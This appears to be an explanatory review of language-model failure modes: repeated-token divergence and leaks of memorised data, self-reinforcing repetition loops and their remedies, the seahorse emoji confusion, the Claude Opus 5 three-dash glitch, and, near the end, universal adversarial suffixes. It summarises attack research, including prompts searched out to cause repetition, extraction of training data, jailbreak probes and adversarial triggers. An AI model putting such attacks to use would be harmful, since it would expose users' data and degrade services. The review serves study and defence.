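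The designs differ in whether the first layer can distinguish one copy from many. With an ordinary softmax, a text of identical tokens gives the same output v whatever its length. A gate doesn't change this, because every copy enters the first layer with the same hidden state and so gets the same gate. With a learned bias, and a score of s for every copy, the output for n copies is

```
n × exp(s) / [exp(b) + n × exp(s)] × v
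```

If s is 0 and b is 5, this gives 0.007 × v for one copy and 0.87 × v for 1,000 copies. The learned bias could therefore help a model recognise a long run, but the calculation does not show that gpt-oss uses this information.

One published test seems encouraging. In March 2026, AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reported that gpt-oss-20b had passed 254 of 256 repeated-token tests. The tests came from Garak, a program that tries known attacks on language models. According to AVID, the tests check whether a model leaks data when it repeats a string many times. AVID's report does not include the number of repeats or the exact rule for passing.

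This result can't show that the attention design prevented divergence, mainly because the report doesn't compare gpt-oss-20b with a version that uses an ordinary softmax. The test examined the model's replies, not its internal activity, and the model still has sinks. A model can also diverge without leaking anything, as Llama 1 did in Nasr and colleagues' experiment. Post-training may have taught gpt-oss to refuse such requests or stop early, and the runs may have been too short to create false sinks, which took 4,000 copies in Llama 3 8B.

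None of the studies of altered attention described above reports such a comparison for repeated words. For a decisive test, researchers could train three models on the same public data, one with ordinary attention, one with a learned bias and one with gates. Before any post-training, which could teach the models to refuse, they would test each model on runs of 50 to 10,000 copies of a word, using many different words. At each length, they would measure the attention on the copies, the size of the copies' hidden states and the probability of another repeat. They could also search the output for memorised text.

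Adding Yona and colleagues' one-neuron patch to the ordinary model would help separate false sinks from dilution as causes of divergence. If the patched and gated models kept repeating at lengths where the ordinary one diverged, false sinks would be the main cause. If all of them diverged at about the same length, even though the patched and gated models had no false sinks, dilution would be the better explanation. The 1.7-billion-parameter models that Qiu and colleagues trained with and without gates would suit a first attempt that needs less compute.

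## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

A model gets stuck because each copy of a passage in its own output makes another copy more likely, until any other continuation is very unlikely. This is nearly the reverse of repeated-token divergence, where the user supplies the repetition and the model departs from it. Ordinary inputs can start a loop, such as a request for a long list or a hard mathematics problem. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, are especially prone to loops.

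### Early remedies

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) credits Holtzman and others with drawing wide attention to the problem in 2020, under the name "neural text degeneration". Models that almost always chose their most probable next token wrote bland text that often repeated itself. Holtzman and others proposed top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, discards the rest, and draws at random from those it kept.

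Welleck and others instead changed the training with a method called "unlikelihood", which adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for a token that would repeat earlier text, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The penalty rises from 0.1 when p is 0.1 to 2.3 when p is 0.9. In 2023, Huayang Li and others found that models' repetition correlated with repetition in their training text. Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models.

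### How a loop feeds itself

The usual explanation for the growing probability is the induction head, an attention head that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a model has written "Wait, let me check" and later writes "Wait, let" again. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded in the hidden state of "me" that the previous token was "let". The induction head at the second "let" matches the current token to that record, attends to "me", and raises its score as the next token. This helps the model reuse names and follow patterns, but in a loop every earlier copy supplies another match.

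Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the effect in eleven open models by repeating Wikipedia sentences up to 200 times. The probability of the next token in the sentence rose steeply over the first few copies, then more slowly in most models. After 200 copies, the typical probability was about 99.75% in Llama-3.2-3B and about one in 66 million short of 100% in Gemma-2-9B.

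Feed-forward layers contribute too. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hiraoka and Inui (2025) identified "repetition neurons" and changed the probability of repeated tokens by intervening on them.

The attention sink may also help keep a loop going. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model attended mostly to the sink and to its latest 128 tokens. Once repeated text fills those 128 tokens, the model attends to little besides that text and the sink.

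### How long a loop lasts

If a repeated passage has L tokens, the probability Q of completing one more copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If Q stays the same, the average number of further copies follows from it:

```
Q            = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_L
mean further = Q / (1 − Q)
```

The last column of the table gives the chance that a loop continues for 150 more copies, which is enough for a 20-token sentence to fill a 3,000-token limit.

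| Chance of another copy | Average further copies | Chance of 150 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | Under 0.0001% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 22% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 86% |

A loop therefore lasts 100 cycles on average when Q is 0.99 and 1,000 when Q is 0.999, counting the cycle in which it breaks off. Real loops can last longer because Q usually rises as they continue.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it never leaves a loop if every token in the loop ranks first. The probabilities don't have to be high, since greedy decoding will always pick a token with a probability of 0.4 if the next most probable token has 0.3.

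Top-p sampling can also trap a model in a loop, even though its inventors meant it to reduce repetition. With a threshold of 0.9, a token whose probability is at least 0.9 becomes the only candidate. If this holds for every token in the repeated passage, the model cannot leave the loop. Chen and Wang found that half of the sentences reached this state after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. A temperature below 1 makes this more likely because it raises the probability of the leading token before the threshold is applied. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with a probability of 0.823 before the adjustment is guaranteed to become the only candidate.

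A model that samples from its full vocabulary can always leave a loop, but in one test this helped only slightly. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output, such as tables and JSON. At a temperature of 0.6, 59 of 360 outputs looped until the length limit with the recommended settings, and 53 did when the model could sample any token. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number to 24.

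### Reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. The table shows the results for greedy decoding.

| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
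| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Larger models in the same family looped less, and loops mostly disappeared at high temperatures. Harder problems generally led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models were exceptions. They often found the answer and then endlessly generated statements that they would now present it, so easy problems gave them more chances to loop.

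The OpenThinker3 models were trained on reasoning generated by QwQ-32B, which rarely loops. If they had learned its behaviour perfectly, they would not loop much more often than it does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

They demonstrated one such error with an artificial maze. A single corridor leads from the start to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. The training examples take the correct next step with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but the correct path is hard to identify. A model that can't tell the five paths apart spreads the 0.7 evenly, so each path gets 0.14. Returning to the start is now the most probable move, and greedy decoding chooses it every time. More generally, if the easy move has probability p and the model can't distinguish n hard ones,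 looping becomes the top choice when

```
p > (1 − p) / n
```

A transformer with about 85 million parameters behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts, compared with the 20% that guessing a path would achieve. When the paths were shorter and easier to learn, it hardly looped and almost always succeeded.

In a second version, the examples took one of the five paths at random each time and returned to the start only after a dead end. The model learned slightly uneven probabilities and tended to favour the same path on each visit, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same dead end. Greedy decoding succeeded in 44% of attempts, while higher temperatures succeeded in about 99%. The second-ranked path also tended to stay the same between visits, even though greedy decoding never chose it, so the model copying its past choices can't be the whole explanation.

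In the maze, a little repetition in the training data was also enough to strengthen a loop. When one training example in a thousand was a walk back and forth between the start and the junction, the probability of returning rose from about 0.3 towards 1 as a loop continued.

Real reasoning is harder to divide into moves, but one AIME problem produced a similar pattern. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, kept restating that each two-letter word consists of a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut off its answer just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. Only one of the student's continuations contained a useful new insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. On another problem, the teacher itself looped when it continued from text in which the student had already repeated itself several times. Repetitive earlier text can therefore cause looping in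 a model that would not have started the loop itself.

### Which prompts cause loops

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. Some require calculating hundreds of decimal places by long division or root extraction. Others require long chains of logic, such as finding the liars in a circle of 30 people or moving 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The open models looped even with a mild repetition penalty, a common remedy.

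| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 56% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 27% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62% | 22% | 25% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on only 7% of the 2025 AIME problems, so the type of task matters a lot. Closed models did better than open ones but still looped. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 16.1%.

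The benchmark separates loops of digits from loops of sentences. Digit loops affected all kinds of models, while sentence loops were common only in reasoning models. Some digit loops may be correct answers. One sample problem is to give 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimals are zeros. The test counts more than 500 tokens of repeated digits as a loop, so it could count this correct answer as one if the model's tokenizer gives every digit its own token.

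Duan and colleagues report no significant link between size and looping, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. However, in their results, the R1-Distill-Qwen models loop less as size increases, at every temperature. The Qwen3 models show no such trend, perhaps because most of their failures are digit loops, which depend less on size. Size probably helps when it lets a model find the next step in an argument, but not when the task calls for long runs of similar digits.

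Before a model starts repeating whole sentences, it usually returns to the same idea in different words, often with "But" or "Wait". The verbatim loop itself can start with other words. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, " the" started 11.4% of the loops and "Wait" started 2.6%.

Requests for long factual lists also reliably trigger repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 models to list things such as television episodes and constellations. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". The numbering continued correctly, so a check for exact repetition could miss this failure. When asked for the episodes of *The Wire*, the 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts with reasoning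 switched on and in none with it off.

*LoopGuard* (2026) notes that attackers can also search for prompts that cause sustained repetition. Even a short, ordinary question may cause it. In *Does the developers know this model has thought loop issues?*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, appleseedered reports that one model looped "99.9% of the time" when asked to name a painting of a disillusioned clown on a chair. That figure is one user's estimate. Like the list requests, the prompt depends on a fact the model may not be able to recall.

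Other user reports are harder to interpret. In *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a user of gpt-oss-120b describes loops with three hosting companies, so a fault at any one of them is an unlikely cause. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Constantly Repeating itself* links the problem to a recent model update. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Workspace Agent stuck in a loop*, describes an agent running GPT-5.5 that kept returning the same message no matter what the user wrote. The user could not reproduce the problem on demand, and a fault in the surrounding software could cause the same behavior.

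Agents can also repeat actions. In *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B worked on programming tasks with a compressed record of its earlier steps. It failed 85% of the runs that contained a loop and 68% of the others. Loops probably caused some of the extra failures, but harder tasks could also have led to both the loops and the failures.

### Sampling penalties

The simplest remedy is to make repeated tokens less likely during sampling. The common "repetition penalty" lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, dividing positive scores by a number such as 1.1 and multiplying negative scores by it. A score of 20 therefore drops by 1.8, while a score of 5 drops by less than 0.5. This difference is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score would change the penalties but not the original probabilities.

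A strong penalty also penalizes repetition that the text needs. At a setting of 1.3, Gemma 4 E4B could no longer write proper Rust code. It had already used the command "writeln!", so it wrote "writable!" instead, which doesn't exist. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code deteriorated until it reached the length limit. A setting of 1.15 left the code intact and reduced loops in several cases.

DRY, a method popular with people who run models on their own computers, penalises repeated sequences instead of single tokens. If a token would extend a match of m earlier tokens, DRY lowers its score by

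```
0.8 × 1.75^(m − 2)      for m ≥ 2
```

DRY gives a ten-token match a penalty of 70, enough to break any loop that Chen and Wang measured. But to protect formatting, it stops counting a match at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. In a JSON record with at most six tokens between such marks, the longest match is five tokens and the penalty never exceeds 4.3. In tests on passages with marks at this spacing, 61% of loops continued, compared with 0.2% when there were eight tokens between marks.

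Chen and Wang propose counting copies instead. If the same 24 tokens have already led to the same next token c times, and c is at least 2, the penalty is

```
0.8 × 3^(c − 2)
```

The penalty reaches 21.6 at the fifth recurrence, regardless of the passage's punctuation. The researchers tested it both alongside DRY and in place of DRY's own penalty, on 1,800 structured outputs from five models. The accuracy results cover two of the models on mathematics problems.

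| Method | Loops that reached the length limit | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 319 | None |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY with the count penalty | 0 | Similar to DRY |
| Count penalty alone | 1 | About none |

DRY lowers accuracy because mathematical working constantly reuses expressions. The count penalty largely avoids this by applying only after long, repeated matches, but it still interferes with copying text. On a strict copying test, two models succeeded in 77% of attempts with the recommended settings, 43% with the count penalty alone and 14% with DRY. The count penalty is the best of these options for reasoning, but a service that copies documents would need to switch it off.

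### Training models not to loop

Raising the temperature helps a model escape more loops but doesn't correct what it has learned. In a version of the maze whose training examples also explored wrong paths, a model at a temperature of 1 took 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have taken 25. At high temperatures, OpenThinker3 models wrote much longer answers than their teacher, even though most loops had disappeared.

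Liquid AI's method, Antidoom, retrains a model at the point where a loop begins. It collects the model's own looping answers and finds the first token of the first repeat in each. It then trains a low-rank adapter to make that token less likely and up to 20 plausible alternatives more likely, while keeping other tokens' scores nearly fixed. Loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% of answers in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Test scores also rose because the models could finish answers that loops had previously cut short.

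After this training, both models did best at low temperatures and worse near 1. Much of the apparent benefit of high temperatures for reasoning may therefore come from escaping loops, at least in these small models. The training has to stop early, because longer training damaged the models and often created new loops. Liquid AI sometimes needed a second round when other tokens began to trigger loops. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes using the same method in a short stage before reinforcement learning.

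Ordinary post-training can also reduce loops if developers target them. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports how often a smaller model looped after each stage. The rate was 15.7% before post-training, 15.0% after training on example answers, 4.3% after training on preferred answers, and 0.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee fewer loops, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus had more of it than Phi-4-reasoning and looped just as often.

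For agents, *DeLoop* trains the model to choose a different action at points where it previously repeated one. On new tasks, the model repeated the action at 6.0% of such points, down from 15.6%. Simply penalising repeated actions during reinforcement learning worked about as well, at 5.6%.

### Catching a loop early

Duan and colleagues try to stop sentence loops before exact repetition begins. A simple classifier gives each sentence a score x based on the model's hidden states, and the detector keeps a running total:

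```
S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)
```

Here r is the average score for text without loops. If r is 1, scores of 3, 3 and 3 raise the total to 2, 4 and 6. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 produce totals of 2, 1 and 0, so one odd sentence has little lasting effect. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

The detector caught 64% to 76% of loops in eight models, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition started, but it also raised an alarm in 24% to 34% of answers without loops. After an alarm, the software can insert an instruction to conclude and give the answer. This let 88% of the looping answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reach the end of their reasoning, compared with 80% when the software waited for three repeated sentences. An answer that reaches the end may still be wrong, and an early alarm could cut off useful work. Waiting for a few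 exact repeats seems safer for most services, because the gain from earlier detection is small.

### Editing neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues changed components of each Gemma 4 model without training. In the smallest model, they reversed the effect of one neuron and strengthened another. They switched off three neurons in the next model, 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model, and three of the alternative feed-forward networks in a fourth. On new prompts and random seeds, the number of answers that looped fell from 46 to 12 out of 384, with no measurable loss on general tests.

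These edits don't reveal a single mechanism behind loops. In the fourth model, and in the smallest model with reasoning switched on, the evidence did not show that the chosen edits worked better than random edits of the same kind. The ranking of neurons also differed between loops, even for the same prompt.

When the two larger models could write longer responses, many of their remaining failures were repeated self-corrections, worded slightly differently each time, about a fact they apparently could not recall. Neither a neuron edit nor a sampling penalty can supply the missing fact, so a model also needs to learn when to say that it doesn't know.

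## Why did a seahorse emoji and three dashes derail recent models?

The seahorse emoji derailed models because they treated it as real and then had no way to write it. Three dashes derailed Claude Opus 5 because it often took them for part of an unfinished document and continued it. Both inputs consist of common words or symbols, so under-trained tokens are unlikely to have caused either failure.

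### An emoji that does not exist

Unicode has never included a seahorse emoji. Some people are sure that it once did, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, and several language models gave the same answer. In September 2025, a post on X showed GPT-5 failing to produce the emoji, which inspired a small benchmark, SeahorseBench (2025). A model would typically confirm that the emoji existed, write a tropical fish or a horse, correct itself and try again. In one reply published by Artificial Analysis, the model produced a unicorn, a lobster, a dragon and a kangaroo, and wrote several times that it had found the answer.

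*llms and the seahorse emoji* (duncan.dev, 2025) quotes two possible reasons for the initial "yes" from Theia Vogel, an independent researcher. Models may have learned the error from people who make it too, or they may have generalised from the many sea animals that do have emoji. There was also a formal proposal for a seahorse emoji, which was rejected in 2018.

A factual error of this kind does not explain the string of wrong animals. Vogel investigated that in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), a post on vgel.me, with a technique called the logit lens. The technique comes from *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. It applies the output matrix to the hidden state of a middle layer, although the model itself uses that matrix only after the last one:

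```
scores at layer l = E_out × norm(h_l)
```

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, and norm is the model's final normalisation step. The result shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. This works reasonably well because every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a partial prediction can often be read from an intermediate layer.

*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) describes Vogel's findings in detail. In the late layers, the hidden state came to represent something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". This kind of combination produces the right character for animals that have an emoji, but the output matrix has no row for a seahorse emoji, so the nearest existing emoji gets the highest score. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes the same explanation from Brian Huang, with a fish as the nearest match.

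An invented example with three coordinates (sea, horse and emoji) shows why nothing in the output warns of the gap. Suppose the final hidden state is (0.9, 0.7, 1), and the vocabulary contains only three relevant entries:

| Entry | Row in the output matrix | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 1.9 | 47% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 1.7 | 39% |
| The word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 14% |

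A seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1) would have scored 2.6 and had a probability of 49%. Without that emoji, the fish gets almost as high a probability, because the softmax makes the probabilities of the available entries sum to one. A poor match can therefore get as high a probability as a good one.

The fish then becomes part of the input. Its embedding is well trained, so the model can recognise it as a fish and not a seahorse. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a writer named van der Meulen, who suggests that a correction is then the most likely continuation because training text contains many statements followed by corrections. If the model still treats the seahorse emoji as real, the correction leads to another attempt, which fails for the same reason. As in other loops, each attempt stays in the input and makes another more likely.

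### Is it a gap in the vocabulary?

Unicode has no seahorse emoji, so a model has no correct bytes to output for one. Most current tokenizers can spell any Unicode character in bytes, including emoji newer than the vocabulary. The tropical fish is F0 9F 90 A0 in UTF-8 and the horse face is F0 9F 90 B4, so a model that writes them byte by byte picks the animal only with the last byte. For a seahorse, no last byte is correct. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge is correct and only its output vocabulary falls short, so more factual training would not help. This seems wrong on both counts, since the emoji is missing from Unicode itself.

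The claim that a seahorse emoji exists is also an ordinary factual error. A model that had learned there is no such emoji could answer "no" without searching for one.

Spicker compares the seahorse emoji with reports on Reddit that models mishandle the rare word "ununderstandable", for example by denying that it is a word. The comparison is weak because a model can write that word from common pieces, and doubting a rare word is a different mistake from trying to write a character that doesn't exist.

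Futurism's *In Its Confusion* instead links the behaviour to ChatGPT's tendency to please its users. That could explain why the model kept trying, but not why its first attempts were so often sea animals or horses. The logit lens does explain this, although it only shows what a hidden state resembles. A more direct test would be to prevent an open model from writing an emoji that does exist, such as the dolphin, and see whether requests for it produced the same string of near misses.

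### How common is the seahorse failure?

The available polls and benchmarks show that the failure affected models from several companies, but they don't provide reliable failure rates. SeahorseBench made 360 calls to six models, including gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It reports an average "delusion score" of 123.67, which is not a percentage of wrong answers. In an undated poll by the AI company Opper, GPT-5 voted that the emoji exists and gave its code point as U+1F99F, which belongs to the mosquito emoji. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly voted no. Each model voted only once, so the poll shows only that the two could give different answers.

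Some later models correctly state that there is no dedicated seahorse emoji. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, although it still voted for presenting one when the only alternative was an unhelpful message. This is some evidence that training can remove the factual error. There appears to be no published test of the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether any still fall into the loop.

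### A message that looks unfinished

The second failure appeared in late July 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) traces it to two posts on X on 27 July. Two days later, another post spread a second version of the prompt, "see the below" followed by a long dash. Claude sometimes replied, sensibly, that nothing was attached. At other times it wrote a short story, a fragment of mathematics or something that looked like another user's request, such as one to darken a children's story about a duck.

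The most systematic tests are from the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, which reports 649 calls through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and 720 through Anthropic's own API. Claude Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis of its own failure, while the blogger mostly directed the work. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol, then reviewed the work, and two findings did not hold up. The blogger published the scripts and raw responses, so others can check them. Claude's involvement matters little for token counts, but more for judgements such as whether a reply is a "document".

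In the first experiment, each message consisted of a few characters, with no other instructions. The table shows the average length of the replies.

| Message | Tokens in the reply |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| `----------` | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| hi | 34 |

The usual reply to two dashes was that the message looked empty. Six other inputs, including three full stops and the HTML code for a horizontal line, did not trigger the failure, and the average reply to each was between 84 and 223 tokens long.

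These averages are rough because the experiment spread 72 calls over 15 messages, or about five calls per message. One set of ten identical calls with three dashes produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens, and a single reply of 4,867 tokens adds almost 1,000 to an average of five. The difference between two dashes and three is probably real, since three dashes kept producing documents in later tests, but the ranking of the triggers could easily change in a larger sample.

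The exact condition that triggers the failure remains unknown. Austin's Nerdy Things concludes that the trigger is valid Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text in which `##` starts a heading and `---` draws a dividing line, but the results don't quite fit. Under the common Markdown rules, a lone `-` or `1.` is an empty list item and a lone `>` is an empty quotation, yet none of these caused the failure. `===` did, though it has no special meaning on its own, and so did "See the below", which is mostly plain English. All the triggers can suggest that more text will follow, but so can a list number like `1.`, which didn't cause the failure.

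A more informative test used the start of a file header, of the kind that blogging software reads:

```
---
layout: post
```

Some replies began with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:". Added to the user's last word, these make "post_id:", "post_title:" and "post_categories:", which are plausible names for more entries in such a file. The model had continued the user's text exactly where it stopped, although the chat template normally puts marker tokens between the message and the reply.

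Context also mattered. Claude had treated "The quick brown fo" as a cut-off message, but when a title inside a file header broke off in the same way, it continued the header.

### Losing track of whose turn it is

One of the first users to post about the failure guessed that Claude treated the user's turn as unfinished. If that is right, telling the model that it is in a conversation should help.

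Austin's Nerdy Things tested this with different system prompts, the developer's instructions that come before a conversation. With the single sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and reasoning switched off, Claude still wrote documents in 9 of 12 attempts. With reasoning on but no system prompt, it still did so in 10 of 12. Combining that sentence with reasoning reduced the count to 1 of 12. With the earlier prompt, which told Claude that it was chatting with a user, the count was 0 of 24. A true failure rate of up to about 12% could still produce no failures in 24 attempts, so rare cases may remain.

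The larger tests suggest that reasoning helps mainly when something else has already established that there is a conversation. In an earlier run on Bedrock, reasoning alone had seemed to fix the problem. Replies averaged 209 tokens at the highest reasoning setting and 2,794 with reasoning off, but each average came from only four calls.

Claude also made the opposite mistake in two runs, writing text in a user's voice and then reasoning about it as if a user had sent it. One invented message was about making mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother and broke off at "Am I". Claude guessed the rest of the question and answered with advice on the dough. The discussion in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* similarly reports that when users asked Claude why it had written such a reply, it attributed the text to them. Nicholls had the same experience.

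In another failure, Claude's reasoning, which should have been hidden, appeared in a reply. Claude drafted a suitable request for clarification within the first 1,500 characters, but then repeatedly announced that it was finished, writing "Done." alone on 27 lines. It delivered the draft only after more than 5,000 characters. Such leaks occurred in about 1% of the responses.

The likely explanation is that the model learned two conflicting cues. In pre-training text, a dividing line or the words "see the below" nearly always have more text after them. In post-training, the marker at the end of a user's message means that a reply comes next. Few users send only a dividing line, so Claude may have had little practice with cases where the two cues conflict. A system prompt that mentions a user would strengthen the second cue. This explanation fits the behaviour, but only researchers with access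 to Claude's weights could check whether the model relies too little on the marker. Vogel's analysis did not have this limitation, because the logit lens works on any model whose weights are public.

### A base model with Claude's habits

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* compares the model to a base model, and variants of the prompt support the comparison. Changing the words to "see the math proof below" or "see the story below" led the model to write a proof or a story, much as early base models did when prompted.

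The comparison has limits, and these outputs are not a representative sample. Much of the text Claude wrote in users' voices contained its own favourite expressions, such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing". Many of the invented users were manic, suicidal or trying to talk Claude out of its rules. One commenter on the post thought this showed that the model was drawing on safety examples from post-training, while another thought people were simply sharing the most shocking results. Nicholls, who studies delusions, got many outputs about them, but Claude could use saved notes about that work.

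Anthropic's post-training evidently still had an effect, but opinions differ on whether its safety training held. Austin's Nerdy Things concludes that the failure is not a jailbreak, partly because Claude rejected an instruction to act as a chatbot with a hidden "shadow self". A couple of such probes are too few to settle the question. Nicholls never saw Claude comply with a harmful request when writing as itself, but did get a vivid overdose scene and other passages that could upset a vulnerable reader. The clearest risk is therefore disturbing text that the user didn't request.

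Some harmless fragments triggered refusals instead. Claude's interface refused all 12 attempts at the unfinished title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of", but none of 12 when the title lacked the number or had "Blacksmith" in place of "Cartographer". Of the 720 calls to Anthropic's interface, 10.7% ended in a refusal. Some refusals came after the model had generated 45 to 70 tokens, which the interface withheld. The filter may have reacted to the start of Claude's output rather than to the title, but the published results don't show this.

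### Leaked prompts or a serving fault?

Some users suspected that Claude was showing them other people's messages. Nicholls considers this extremely unlikely, though impossible to disprove. The outputs included details from Nicholls's own saved notes, which could not have come from a stranger's conversation, and Claude has seen enough user messages in training to invent new ones.

The recurring themes in the blog's tests also count against a leak. Of 160 early responses, 8.75% mentioned cartography or a cartographer in the first line. Several runs produced different stories with the same title, "The Cartographer's Confession". Claude completed the title "The Cartographer of" with something absent, such as "Unwritten" or "Silence", in 10 of 12 attempts, but in none of 24 attempts when the title named a cobbler instead. A random selection of private messages would hardly mention mapmakers so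 often, but a model given almost no input might well default to subjects it often writes about.

Claude's outputs could still be memorised training data. When ChatGPT diverged on repeated words, it released text it had memorised, and a leak of that kind would not require access to anyone's current conversation. To test for this, researchers would have to compare Claude's outputs with large collections of known text, as Nasr and colleagues did for ChatGPT.

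A fault in the software that runs the model is harder to exclude. Austin's Nerdy Things first considered whether part of the chat template had leaked into the replies, but rejected the idea because no fixed template could turn "post" into "post_id". That rules out a stray piece of text, but the software might still have sometimes left out the marker at the end of the user's message. The model would then see an unfinished text and continue it, as it did in the test.

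Other results make a missing marker less likely. The failure occurred on both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, and adding a description of the conversation largely eliminated it, though this would not restore a missing marker. Claude also handled broken-off prose correctly every time. To explain these results, a formatting fault would have to affect only some messages and become harmless when the system prompt changed. A simpler explanation is that Claude doesn't always respect the marker, but Anthropic could settle the question by checking which tokens Claude received.

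### Why it is not a glitch token

Tang and colleagues claim that the Claude Opus 5 case is a glitch token, citing only the LessWrong post. None of the ten models they tested is a Claude model, and the post does not show that Claude fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of any token.

The available evidence suggests that the three dashes are not a glitch token. They are very common in documents and program files, so their token is unlikely to be under-trained. Claude continued the file header in a suitable format, which suggests that it read the dashes correctly. Several unrelated strings set off the same behaviour, and a system prompt could stop it. Replacing the dashes with other tokens, as GlitchPatch does, would not indicate whose turn it was.

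Tang and colleagues also cite a GPT-6 bug report as an example of a glitch token, but the report's title describes an infinite repetition loop, which can occur without a defective token.

### Has Anthropic fixed it?

Nicholls, writing in early August 2026, knew of no public comment from Anthropic. The prompt had triggered the failure easily at first, but from 2 August it no longer did so reliably on Opus 5. The previous model, Opus 4.8, was still more susceptible. A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* also reported that the prompt had stopped working on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website.

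These reports suggest a fix but don't prove one, because results had differed between users from the start. One commenter saw the behaviour in about 70% of attempts on claude.ai. Another failed to reproduce it there in more than 30 attempts, then succeeded through the API. A third compared accounts with the same subscription and concluded that some never showed it. Anthropic may have changed the website's system prompt, the model or the way it routes requests.

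Developers who use Claude through the API can protect themselves without knowing which. The system prompt should say that a user is sending messages and expects replies. A prompt that only tells Claude it is a helpful assistant is not enough, at least with reasoning switched off.

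## Why can a meaningless suffix change a model's answer to many questions?

A meaningless suffix can change many answers because a search selected it for that effect, and because it acts on something the model does in much the same way for every input. In early text classifiers, suffixes often acted on a shortcut learned from the training data, such as treating a negative word as a sign of contradiction. In chat models, the most effective suffixes supply much of the information that reaches the last few tokens before the reply, so less of it comes from the user's request.

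### One word that changes a classifier's answer

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single pattern, almost invisible to people, that made a classifier mislabel most photographs it was added to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a text equivalent in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and called it a universal trigger.

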